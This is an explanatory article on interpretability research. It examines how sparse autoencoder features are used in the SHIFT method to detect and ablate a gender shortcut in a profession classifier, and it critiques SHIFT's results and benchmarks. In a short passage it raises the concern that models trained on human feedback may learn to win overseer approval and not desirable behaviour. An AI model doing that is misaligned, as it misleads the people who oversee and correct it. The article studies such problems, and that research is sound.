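# Sparse autoencoder features as hypotheses about what a classifier learned

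## When training data fit more than one concept

A classifier learns to sort inputs into classes from examples that people have labelled, and those examples may fit more than one rule. Suppose a classifier is trained to identify professions from short biographies, all of which describe either a male professor or a female nurse. A rule based on mentions of universities, publications and hospitals would separate the two classes, and so would a rule based on "he" and "she". Either rule can reach perfect accuracy on the training data and on new biographies of the same two kinds, so accuracy on these biographies doesn't show which rule the classifier learned. The two rules give different answers only for female professors and male nurses.

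Each rule rests on a concept, a property of inputs that a person can state in words. Profession is the intended concept, the one the classifier's makers want it to detect. Gender is the spurious concept, which is only correlated with profession in the training data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used to find out which of the two a classifier relies on before it fails in use. An SAE is a second neural network that rewrites the classifier's internal numbers as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, and a person can often tell what a feature responds to. The features that most influence the output form a list of concepts the classifier may be using, and the person can switch off the features that should not affect the output.

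### The biographies and the classifier

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 real biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to study gender bias in automated hiring. They searched for lines that begin with a name, followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the biography with that first sentence removed. Because people usually write biographies in the third person, the researchers could also label gender from the pronouns, though they acknowledge that these binary labels leave some people out.

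Two entries in Hugging Face's copy of the *bias in bios* dataset show that a single text can indicate both gender and profession. A professor's entry begins with "He" and mentions an open-source simulator, a master's degree in computer science and an adjunct post at the University of Michigan-Dearborn. A nurse's entry begins with "She", mentions treating minor illnesses and lists nursing qualifications. According to Hugging Face, professors make up 29.8 percent of the entries and nurses 4.78 percent.

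In the full dataset, gender and occupation are only loosely correlated. Women make up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test portion, and a simple word-presence classifier recognised 71 percent of the male surgeons but 54.5 percent of the female ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues could measure that gap because their data included female surgeons. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) removed such exceptions in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the label perfectly. For testing, they kept a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, which makes gender and occupation independent.

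Marks and colleagues built their classifier on top of an existing language model, a network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). At each layer and for each token, a language model computes a vector of numbers, its activation. They averaged one layer's activations over all the tokens of a biography and fed the average $\bar{x}$ to a classification head, a small linear model that computes $w \cdot \bar{x} + c$ and outputs "nurse" if the result is positive. Training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $c$, leaving the language model unchanged. A language model will usually have learned about both gender and profession from general text, so $\bar{x}$ carries information about both, and the head can use either or a blend. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear classifiers on activations often score high accuracy while relying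 heavily on spurious correlations.

On the balanced set, a classifier that used only profession would score 100 percent against the profession labels and 50 percent against the gender labels, and one that used only gender would do the reverse. The head on Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, scored 61.9 percent on profession and 87.4 percent on gender. Let $a$ be its profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $k$ its profession accuracy on the other half of the set. Overall profession accuracy is then $(a+k)/2$. On the other half, every wrong profession prediction is a correct gender prediction, so overall gender accuracy is $(a+1-k)/2$. Solving the two equations gives $a \approx 0.99$ and $k \approx 0.25$. The classifier was almost never wrong on male professors and female nurses, the groups it had trained on, but on the other half its predictions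 matched gender about three times in four, so it had learned mostly gender, with some profession mixed in. Accuracy on the ambiguous set could not have shown this, because the profession and gender labels are the same there.

### Spurious correlation

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a system for finding such shortcuts in text classifiers, define a spurious correlation as a pair of a label $y$ and an attribute value $a$ for which

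$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y).$$

By this formula, an attribute is spurious if knowing it changes the probability of the label in the training data. This captures the correlation, but it also makes a nursing degree as spurious as the word "she". *Probing the Probes* instead defines a feature as spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Being a woman is not necessary for being a nurse, but that is a fact about the world and what the task is for. The ambiguous set does not contain it, because its gender and profession columns are identical. Marks and colleagues point out that unintended signals are a problem because they are unintended, not because they predict badly.

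A correlation in the data also does not show that a given model uses it. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava tested such surface cues by editing each one out of the sentences while keeping the meaning, then checking whether the prediction changed. They confirmed nine of ten cues on BERT, an older language model that they had trained on MNLI, and six on RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same pairs. Cues for contradiction that affected BERT's predictions did not affect RoBERTa's. The two models had learned to use different cues from the same data, and it took experiments on the models to show this.

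### Why the usual remedies need separating examples

There is a large literature on curing classifiers of spurious correlations, and most of it assumes that somebody has labelled examples in which the intended and the spurious concept come apart. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) is a typical case. It sorts the training examples into groups by class and spurious attribute, and minimises the loss on the worst group:

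$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \mid g\right].$$

Professors and nurses, split by gender, form four groups, but the ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The worst-group loss is therefore a maximum over those two groups, and a classifier that uses only gender can reduce it to zero. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the head on a small balanced set, which is not available here. Just Train Twice needs no group labels. It trains a first model, treats that model's mistakes as stand-ins for the neglected groups, and gives them more weight when it trains again. But a first model that has learned gender makes hardly any mistakes on the ambiguous set, and none of them can be female professors because the set contains none.

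Spurious correlations can be hard to correct even when the data contain some exceptions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five remedies on image classifiers under conditions they considered realistic, with little data and a very strong correlation that also held in the validation split. Four of the five required group labels, which they note are rarely available in practice, and the automated substitute they tried worked poorly when the imbalance was severe. The validation data contained so few exceptions that choosing between models and settings became unreliable. The ambiguous set is the extreme case, with no exceptions at all.

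De-Arteaga and colleagues tried deleting gendered words. Removing first names and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs" narrowed the gap between the sexes but did not close it. They then trained classifiers to guess gender from the remaining text, on a sample balanced by occupation and gender, and the better one was right 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Words like "husband", "mother" and "women" were among the most predictive, and so many others correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible. Deletion also requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem.

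Ravuru and Srivastava built their system to drop that requirement. A language model proposes candidate cues, and statistical tests filter them. Two of these filters would fail on the ambiguous set. One relies on examples where the cue is present but the label contradicts it, such as a professor's biography that contains "she", and the ambiguous set has no such examples. The other, which is optional, discards any cue that covers nearly all of a class, because such a cue is probably part of the class's definition. It would discard "she" as part of the definition of a nurse. The editing test that follows would still work, since "she" can be changed to "he" in a nurse's biography to see how the output changes, but the cue must first be proposed and pass the filters.

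Training data usually include at least a few examples that fit one concept but not the other, but Marks and colleagues describe two situations in which there may be none. In the first, examples of different classes come from different sources, for instance if the scans of sick patients came from one hospital and those of healthy patients from another. The second is a worry about language models that learn from human feedback. On tasks people can check, an overseer's approval and desirable behaviour may predict the reward equally well, and they may differ only on harder tasks, where reliable labels are scarce.

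Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, gave the general problem a compact statement. Take all the functions whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most some small $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

Any two classifiers in this set give nearly the same predictions on data from that distribution, training or held-out, so no amount of such data gives a reason to prefer one. In the paper's running example, the training data show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the set includes both an animal classifier and a background classifier. Ordinary training returns one member of the set and tends to favour the most salient cue. That may be why the classifier trained on biographies learned gender, since pronouns are frequent and always look the same. The paper's remedy is to train several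 heads at once. Each head has to fit the training labels, while training also pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled data from the intended setting to be statistically independent. One head may then become an animal classifier and another a background classifier, and a single labelled image of a cow in the desert is enough to tell which one is right.

This method needs few labels. In experiments where the spurious attribute predicted the training label perfectly, the method with four labels from the target setting beat two fine-tuning methods with 128. But it still needs the photographs of cows in deserts, though almost all of them can be unlabelled. Lee and colleagues mention that a head could also be chosen without new labels, by showing a person which part of the image each head depends on and letting them judge. Reading an SAE's features is a more ambitious form of that idea.

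In 2024 Samuel Marks framed this situation as the problem of discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. Two classifiers, $C_1$ and $C_2$, satisfy $C_1(x) = C_2(x)$ for every input $x$ from an ambiguous distribution, but only one of them performs the intended task beyond that distribution. The goal is to identify that one using a description of the task in ordinary language and the classifiers' activations. Labelled inputs on which the two differ are not allowed, because they would reveal the answer. In the hard version, unlabelled inputs of that kind are not allowed either. For example, two classifiers might monitor a diamond in a vault, one detecting whether the diamond is there and the other whether it appears on camera. They agree as long as nobody tampers with the camera.

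The ambiguous set of biographies poses the hard version of the problem, with the small difference that there is only one classifier to judge and no sound one to compare it with. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, has since formalized a related difficulty for language models, in which different hypotheses about a model's underlying alignment lead to the same observed behaviour. If behaviour cannot distinguish the candidates, the remaining evidence is inside the network.

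### From neurons to features

Neurons, here meaning single coordinates of an activation, are the natural units to inspect, but they are hard to interpret because they tend to be polysemantic, with one neuron active for many unrelated concepts. Marks and colleagues show a neuron, with a large effect on the biography classifier, that is active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and more strongly on tokens in sentences with capital letters or numbers. They could not tell whether it was related to gender or profession, and they gave up on a neuron-based version of their method for this reason.

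People also rated how interpretable various units were on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, and the thirty neurons with the most effect on the biography task averaged 36.0. Randomly chosen SAE features averaged 52.8, and the thirty with the most effect on the task averaged 81.5. The raters were machine-learning researchers from one Slack channel who were interested in AI safety, so other people's scores would probably vary more, but the gap between neurons and SAE features is wide.

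A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap a little. An SAE is an attempt to recover such directions. It learns a large set of them, its dictionary, and writes each activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction, a vector of length one with as many coordinates as $x$. The number $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how strongly that direction is active on the input, and for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the sum doesn't reconstruct. A feature is one direction and its strength. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many directions as an activation has coordinates.

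The strengths come from an encoder, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E(x-b)+b_E)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constant to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, $x$ without the error term. The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The other charges a price $\lambda$ for every unit of strength, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. Without it, a dictionary this large could rebuild the same activation in endless ways, and there would be little reason to expect readable directions. Marks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and trained on about two billion tokens of general text. No labels enter at any point, and neither does the classification task.

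Suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three features: $v_1 = (1, 0)$, active on female pronouns; $v_2 = (0, 1)$, active on nursing vocabulary; and $v_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, active on passages about women in nursing. Let $b = (0.1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and let some token's activation be $x = (1.3, 1.7)$. Strengths of 1.2 on $v_1$ and 1.7 on $v_2$ rebuild $x$ exactly, at a loss of $0 + 0.1 \times 2.9 = 0.29$. A strength of 2 on $v_3$ alone gives $(1.3, 1.6)$, which leaves an error of $(0, 0.1)$ and a loss of $0.01 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.21$. Training therefore favors the single feature, despite its small error. If $\lambda$ were 0.001, the exact version would have the lower loss. The same activation thus has two readable descriptions, "a woman, and nursing" and "a woman in nursing", and the choice between them depends on $\lambda$, a setting of the SAE. The feature $v_3$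 is awkward for someone who wants to remove gender and keep profession, because it combines the two.

Sparsity also does not guarantee that a feature will match any concept at all. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on an image model. They note this but report that features often match concepts in practice.

### What it means to call a feature a hypothesis

Suppose a feature near the top of the list is labeled "female pronouns" and someone proposes switching it off. The proposal depends on four assumptions, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

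1. The feature means what its label says. A person writes the label after looking at texts on which the feature is active. A feature that looks like "she" might really be "she, in a text about a nurse", and on the ambiguous set nobody could tell these apart. Marks and colleagues read their features with the help of a large general corpus, where one would expect women of many professions to turn up. They stress that this involved no further labelled data and no further classification data. Still, the corpus may supply some of the separation that the training data lack.

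2. The classifier uses the feature. A feature can be active without having any influence. In the numerical example, a head with weights $w = (1, 0)$ would ignore nursing vocabulary, because $w \cdot v_2 = 0$. The label on $v_2$ could be accurate and the feature active in every nurse's biography, and the output would be the same without it.

3. The concept is irrelevant to the task. No measurement on the network can establish this, since it depends on what the classifier is for. With pronouns the judgement is easy. But "women" was also among the words that best predicted gender in the cleaned biographies, and a nurse may well specialise in women's health. De-Arteaga and colleagues themselves suggest that men and women may have different specialisations within an occupation.

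4. The list is complete. Gender may also reach the output through features too weak to make the list, or through the reconstruction error, which has no features to read. Switching off everything suspicious on the list would then leave some of the reliance in place, and the person would have no sign of it.

In SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method from Marks and colleagues, a person inspects the influential features and switches off the irrelevant ones. The method needs all four conditions to hold at least roughly. A mistake about relevance reduces accuracy on the intended concept. A mistake about completeness is worse in one respect, because it leads people to trust a classifier that still has the fault.

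Concept bottleneck models use a fixed set of concepts that people can understand. A domain expert or, in recent work, a language model chooses the concepts beforehand. The model scores an input on each concept, then combines the scores linearly into a prediction. Marks and colleagues built a version for the biographies from twenty keywords, including "nurse", "triage" and "surgery" on one side and "professor", "tenure" and "sabbatical" on the other. They computed how closely a biography's average activation aligned with the vector for each keyword, and trained a head on those twenty numbers.

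Much of what an SAE user must argue for is true here by construction. The head's only inputs are the twenty scores, so the list of inputs is complete, and whoever chose the keywords has already decided that they are relevant. Choosing them requires knowing about professions, but not about gender. The weak point is that the scores may not measure what their names suggest. If the vector for "nurse" lies closer to women's biographies than to men's, the nursing score will carry information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues found something similar. Their network was trained on biographies without the word "she", yet gave the word a great deal of attention when it appeared in the test texts, which they attributed to the ready-made word vectors the network used as input. Rao and colleagues raise the related concern that a network may not be able to detect the concepts somebody has picked for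 it. Their method instead uses an SAE to find the concepts first, then names them and trains the head.

A bottleneck model also replaces the old classifier without showing what that classifier had learned. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs have an advantage on this kind of question. They accept that other methods often do better when the concept is known and the job is to detect it or act on it. SAEs are useful when the concept is unknown, by which they mean that the investigator could not have specified it beforehand, even if it looks familiar once found. The biographies are an imperfect test of this claim because the experimenters had built the ambiguous set around gender and knew what the features should reveal.

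## The SHIFT experiment on profession and gender

Marks and colleagues released the experiment as a preprint in March 2024, using only Pythia-70M. They repeated it on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with more than two billion parameters, for the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. On each model they trained a head on the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses. They then tried to make the resulting classifier predict profession without using any labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses. They used the balanced set, which contains such biographies, to measure how well this worked.

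### The four steps

SHIFT first finds the features that explain the classifier's accuracy on its training data. A person then inspects each of these features and ablates the ones that seem irrelevant to the task by setting their strengths to zero. An optional last step retrains the head on the same training data.

Pythia-70M has six layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, an MLP block processes every token separately, and both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Marks and colleagues trained one SAE each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer, plus one for the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. The head reads the residual stream at the second-to-last layer, so the features that can affect its prediction come from sixteen of these SAEs. Each SAE has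 32,768 features, which makes about 524,000 candidates.

To narrow these down, they gave each feature an attribution score, an estimate of how much the classifier's loss on a labelled biography,

$$m = -\log C(y \mid x),$$

would change if the feature's strength were zero. Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. They summed a feature's effects over all the tokens of a biography and averaged the sums over biographies, so each feature has one score however often it is active. Measuring the effects one at a time would take a separate run of the model for every feature, so they used a gradient-based approximation that handles many features together. Pythia features with a score above 0.1 in absolute value formed the shortlist, which had 67 entries. In *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, the 2024 post that posed the general problem,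 Marks calls the cutoff arbitrary. The Gemma shortlist had 46 entries.

Attribution scores cannot separate gender from profession. On the ambiguous set, "she" and "nurse" predict the same label, so a feature for either word raises the probability of the correct label and can score highly. A person has to inspect the features to tell them apart.

Marks and colleagues inspected the features on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. For each feature, it shows the passages from a large general text corpus on which the feature is most active, and the tokens that the feature makes the language model more likely to predict. They removed a feature from the attention block of layer 3 that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née". They kept a feature from the residual stream of layer 2 that was active on "RN", "nurse" and other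 nursing words. They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features irrelevant to the task.

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* includes a nurse's biography that illustrates the division between gender and profession features. It opens with "She", describes nearly 18 years at a burn treatment centre, lists posts from nursing assistant to nurse manager, and mentions that she is the mother of two. Gender features like those removed in the experiment would be active on "she" and perhaps "mother", and the nursing feature on the job titles. Many of the 55 removed features detect gendered pronouns or names at different points in the network, with ten coming straight after the embeddings, so the 55 features don't represent 55 separate concepts.

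Ablation replaces an activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in R} f_i(x)\, v_i,$$

where $R$ contains the rejected features from the dictionary for that place in the model. The rest of the activation stays, including the reconstruction error. Later layers compute their own activations from $x'$, and the head, with its old weights, reads whatever reaches it. For the optional retraining, Marks and colleagues ran the ablated model over the ambiguous set again and trained a new head on the resulting activations. The language model's own weights never changed.

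The Gemma experiment instead used dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, and there was no dictionary for the embeddings. Some Gemma features are active almost only on the special token that marks the start of a text. They can strongly affect the output, but Marks and colleagues could not interpret them and left them out of both the inspection and the ablation, so any that the classifier was using were still available to it afterwards.

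### Who judged the features, and what they knew

Marks and colleagues decided which features to remove, while the researchers from the Slack channel only rated how interpretable features were. Marks and colleagues knew that gender was the spurious concept because they had built the ambiguous set around it. In the slides for their ICLR talk, they describe the step as "Ablate features that seem related to gender", which is narrower than removing whatever is irrelevant to profession. But the paper counts 55 task-irrelevant Pythia features, and in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* Marks describes 55 of the 67 as associated with gender, so apparently they removed nothing for any other reason.

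This bears on Marks and colleagues' claim that SHIFT removes unintended signals "even without knowing what the signals are ahead of time". They also made the claim in the preprint's introduction, but for the conference version they removed it from there and kept it in the section on SHIFT.

The procedure requires judges to know what the classifier is for, which lets them reject features that nobody expected to find. But the experiment did not test this, because everyone who judged features knew that gender was the problem. That knowledge could make them more willing to reject doubtful features, since they knew something was wrong with the classifier, and it could also help them recognize features related to gender. Someone already thinking about gender would easily see that the feature that promotes "husband" and "née" is about gender. Someone else might think it was about biographical writing,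 and wonder whether nurses' biographies mention family more often than professors' do.

An uninformed judge would probably have caught most of the 55 anyway. Marks calls the interpretation task trivial in this case, and it would be hard to overlook so many features for pronouns and first names. It is less certain what such a judge would do with the borderline features. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators, but they do not report how many people judged each feature or how often they agreed. It would take little effort to test this directly by having several people who know only that the classifier separates professors from nurses go through the same 67 features, then comparing their deletions with the original ones.

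Two later adaptations of the experiment also leave the question open. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the experiment to Gemma-2-9B and again picks out gender-correlated features by hand. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, replaces the human judge with a second classifier that predicts the spurious concept, but training it requires gender labels.

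The experiment does support a weaker claim. People who already suspect gender can remove it without the separating examples that the usual remedies need.

The general corpus may have helped the judges as well. In the comments under *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, a reader asked whether the interpretations depended on texts in that corpus that separate gender from profession. Marks strongly expected that the features would have been about as readable from the ambiguous biographies alone, and thought it rather crazy to suppose that a feature for "she" might respond only to nurses. Marks conceded that such alternatives might be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour. Marks's expectation seems right for pronouns, but it remains a prediction because the judges did use the corpus.

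### Results on the two models

The table gives accuracies in percent on the balanced set. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in predicting profession among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A "skyline" is a comparison method that, unlike SHIFT, is allowed to use the balanced set to choose what to ablate.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
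|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random ablation | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
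| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

As with the original Pythia classifier, the overall profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$, in percent, determine the profession accuracy on each half of the balanced set. It is $P + G - 50$ on male professors and female nurses, who fit the training pattern, and $P - G + 50$ on female professors and male nurses. The difference is $2G - 100$, so a classifier with a gender accuracy of 54% is eight percentage points more accurate on the first half than on the second.

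On Pythia, ablation alone produced most of the improvement. It reduced the difference from about 75 points to 8 and raised profession accuracy from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. Retraining further reduced the difference to 4 points and raised profession accuracy to 93.1 percent. The dictionaries seem to be responsible for part of the shortfall before retraining. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), SHIFT reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5 percent before retraining with more specialised SAEs, compared with 76.0 percent with the original SAEs.

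On Gemma, ablation removed nearly all the reliance on gender but left a poor classifier. Accuracy dropped from 99.6 to 77.5 percent on male professors and female nurses, and rose from 35.8 to 74.5 percent on female professors and male nurses. One of these last two groups scored only 50.0, which implies that the other scored about 99. The ablated classifier was apparently putting far too many people into one profession. A new head can correct that. With retraining, profession accuracy reached 95.0 percent, while gender accuracy rose only from 51.5 to 52.4. Anyone using SHIFT would notice this kind of damage without a balanced set, because accuracy also falls on the ambiguous data.

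*SAEBench* scores this sort of result as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where the three accuracies belong to the ablated classifier, the original one and the oracle. With the profession accuracies in the table, ablation alone scores 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma. With retraining, both come to 1.00 after rounding.

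For Pythia, Marks and colleagues chose the layer that the head reads by its accuracy on held-out ambiguous data, as a practitioner would. Many Gemma layers did equally well on that measure, so they used the balanced set to pick layer 22, where the original head generalised worst. They explain that they wanted the most room for improvement. The starting accuracy of 67.7 percent is therefore the lowest among the layers they considered, and the gain of 27 points might have been smaller at another layer.

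### What the comparisons isolate

The oracle is a head trained on balanced biographies with their true profession labels. It estimates how well a linear head can do with these activations once the labels separate the two concepts. SHIFT with retraining matches the oracle's average accuracy for both models. The Pythia classifier's lead of 0.1 points is not meaningful, because the table gives single figures without error bars. On the worst group, the Pythia classifier trails the oracle by 2.9 points. Its remaining difference between the two halves of the balanced set is 4 points, compared with about minus 1 for the oracle. On Gemma, the difference is nearly 5 points for the retrained classifier and about 1 for the oracle. Both retrained classifiers therefore probably still rely a little on gender.

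For the conference version, Marks and colleagues added a random ablation control, which removes the same number of features as SHIFT but chooses them at random. It had almost no effect, so disturbing the model in 55 places is not enough by itself to weaken its reliance on gender. But the control is easy to beat, because 55 features drawn from half a million will almost never include one from the shortlist, and many will be inactive on the biographies. SHIFT chooses features using both attribution scores and human judgement, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

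Removing 55 random features from the shortlist of 67, or removing all 67, would have come closer to doing so. Marks and colleagues report neither. On Gemma the judges spared only three features, so their contribution, compared with ablating the whole shortlist, is the effect of keeping those three. That effect could be considerable if the three carried much of the information about profession, but the retrained head might have found that information elsewhere.

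The feature skyline tests the human judgement. Like SHIFT, it removes 55 features from the Pythia shortlist and 43 from the Gemma one, but it picks those that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. Because SHIFT did about as well on Pythia and not much worse on Gemma, Marks and colleagues conclude that the judges' choices were optimal or nearly so. But the two selections had to overlap heavily. Any two sets of 55 features from the same 67 share at least 43, and any two sets of 43 from the same 46 share at least 40. On Gemma, the selections differed by at most three features, yet profession accuracy differed by 4.8 points, so a few borderline judgements can matter. The skyline also uses the same shortlist as SHIFT, so it doesn't test gender features that fell below the cutoff.

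The skyline's reported worst-group accuracy on Pythia, 62.9 percent, looks wrong. It is 13 points below SHIFT's 76.0, which would be odd because the skyline has more information. It is also inconsistent with the skyline's other scores. If the four groups are of equal size, a profession accuracy of 88.5 percent and a gender accuracy of 54.3 percent imply that the classifier averaged 84.2 percent on profession for female professors and male nurses. If one of those groups scored 62.9, the other would have to score over 100. The same problem arises for male professors and female nurses, whose average is higher still, so the worst group could not have scored below about 68. The figure may be a misprint or come from a different run, and it would be unwise to read much into SHIFT's lead.

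Concept bottleneck probing, the model built on twenty profession keywords, is the only other method in the table that, like SHIFT, uses no labelled exceptions. Its head is trained from scratch on the ambiguous set, so the fair comparison is with SHIFT after retraining. SHIFT's profession accuracy is then 9.8 points higher on Pythia and 4.8 points higher on Gemma. On Gemma, however, the bottleneck has the lower gender accuracy, at 50.1 against 52.4, and it does far better than SHIFT without retraining. Some of its weakness on Pythia may come from the keyword vectors, which are taken from the small model's own activations and were so similar to one another that Marks and colleagues had to subtract their average before the method worked well. The table omits the simplest alternative, which is to delete gendered words from the biographies before training. *SHIFT relies on token-level features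 to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that this does about as well as SHIFT.

Marks and colleagues abandoned the neuron version of SHIFT at the inspection step because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons on the list. They instead ran the neuron skyline, which needs no interpretation. It uses the balanced set to find the 55 Pythia neurons or 43 Gemma neurons most involved in predicting gender, and sets each to its average value. Even with the advantage of using the balanced set, it did much worse than SHIFT. Their explanation is that the neurons most involved in predicting gender are also useful for predicting profession, so removing them makes both predictions worse.

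The Gemma results fit this explanation. Accuracy on female professors and male nurses fell from 35.8 to 30.8 percent, so the classifier followed gender more closely after the ablation, as expected if the neurons carried much information about profession. The Pythia results are less clear. Accuracy on female professors and male nurses rose from 24.5 to 52.3 percent, while accuracy on male professors and female nurses hardly changed, from 99.3 to 98.7, which could equally mean that the ablation was too small. In a separate experiment on subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues needed about 100 features and error terms to account for most of Pythia's performance, but around 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Ablating 55 neurons may therefore have much less effect than ablating 55 features, and a skyline with several hundred neurons might have come closer to SHIFT. Choosing those neurons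 would still have required the balanced set, since nobody could have identified them by interpretation.

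## Choosing a dictionary

SHIFT can only remove features that some SAE has learned, so the choice of SAE limits what it can remove. Marks and colleagues trained their own SAEs for Pythia-70M and used the public Gemma Scope ones for Gemma-2-2B. In both cases, someone had to decide which layers to cover, how many features each dictionary should have, and how many could be active at once. The average number of active features per token is the dictionary's L0. An SAE with an L0 of 80 describes each token's activation using, on average, about 80 of its thousands of features.

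The architecture determines how an SAE keeps the other features at zero. The standard SAE adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of strength to its training loss, which sets L0 only indirectly. The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If a token contains a concept at strength $a$, and no other active feature overlaps with that concept's direction, training pushes the feature's strength $f$ toward the minimum of $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Ablating the feature then leaves $\lambda/2$ of the concept in the reconstruction error.

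Newer architectures don't penalize feature strength. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the strongest $N \times K$ across a batch of $N$ tokens, so some tokens get more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes any strength below it. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to preserve broad concepts alongside narrow ones. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) instead lets the number of active features depend on how complex the text is. In its example on Pythia-160M, the number ranged from 103 for simple texts to 394 for complex ones.

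### A score that grew out of SHIFT

Researchers had mostly compared SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated SHIFT to create a test closer to what people use SAEs for. Their test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a head trained on an ambiguous set. A second classifier, trained on labels for the spurious concept, replaces the person who judges features. The test ablates the $N$ features with the highest attribution scores for that second classifier, then measures the first head's accuracy on the balanced set. In an alternative version, a language model judges the features, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.81 with scores obtained without that filter.

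The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves. For SHIFT before retraining, this share was 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma. The Gemma figure understates the dictionaries' quality, since a retrained head matched the oracle. SCR has no retraining step, so it can give a low score to a dictionary that would work well for SHIFT.

The version in *SAEBench* averages over four pairs of professions, with gender as the second concept, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with review sentiment as the second concept. When Karvonen and colleagues trained heads for professors and nurses on Gemma-2-2B, the heads mostly learned profession, with 86 percent accuracy on profession and 64 percent on gender. They had to reverse the test to leave room for improvement, ablating profession features to improve the prediction of gender. The heads hardly learned gender when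 the training batch was large. Marks and colleagues had chosen a Gemma layer where the head did rely on gender, so the two results are compatible, but they show that the learned concept can depend heavily on settings unrelated to the task.

SCR needs data with two labels per text. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to any dataset with several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. It trains one classifier per class, finds the features that contribute most to each, and ablates one class's features at a time. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the features for class $i$. Counting losses of accuracy as positive, the score is

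$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

If ablating each class's features lowers the accuracy of its own classifier by 30 points and that of every other classifier by 2, the score is 0.28. A dictionary whose features mix dentists with accountants would score lower, because ablating those features would damage both classifiers.

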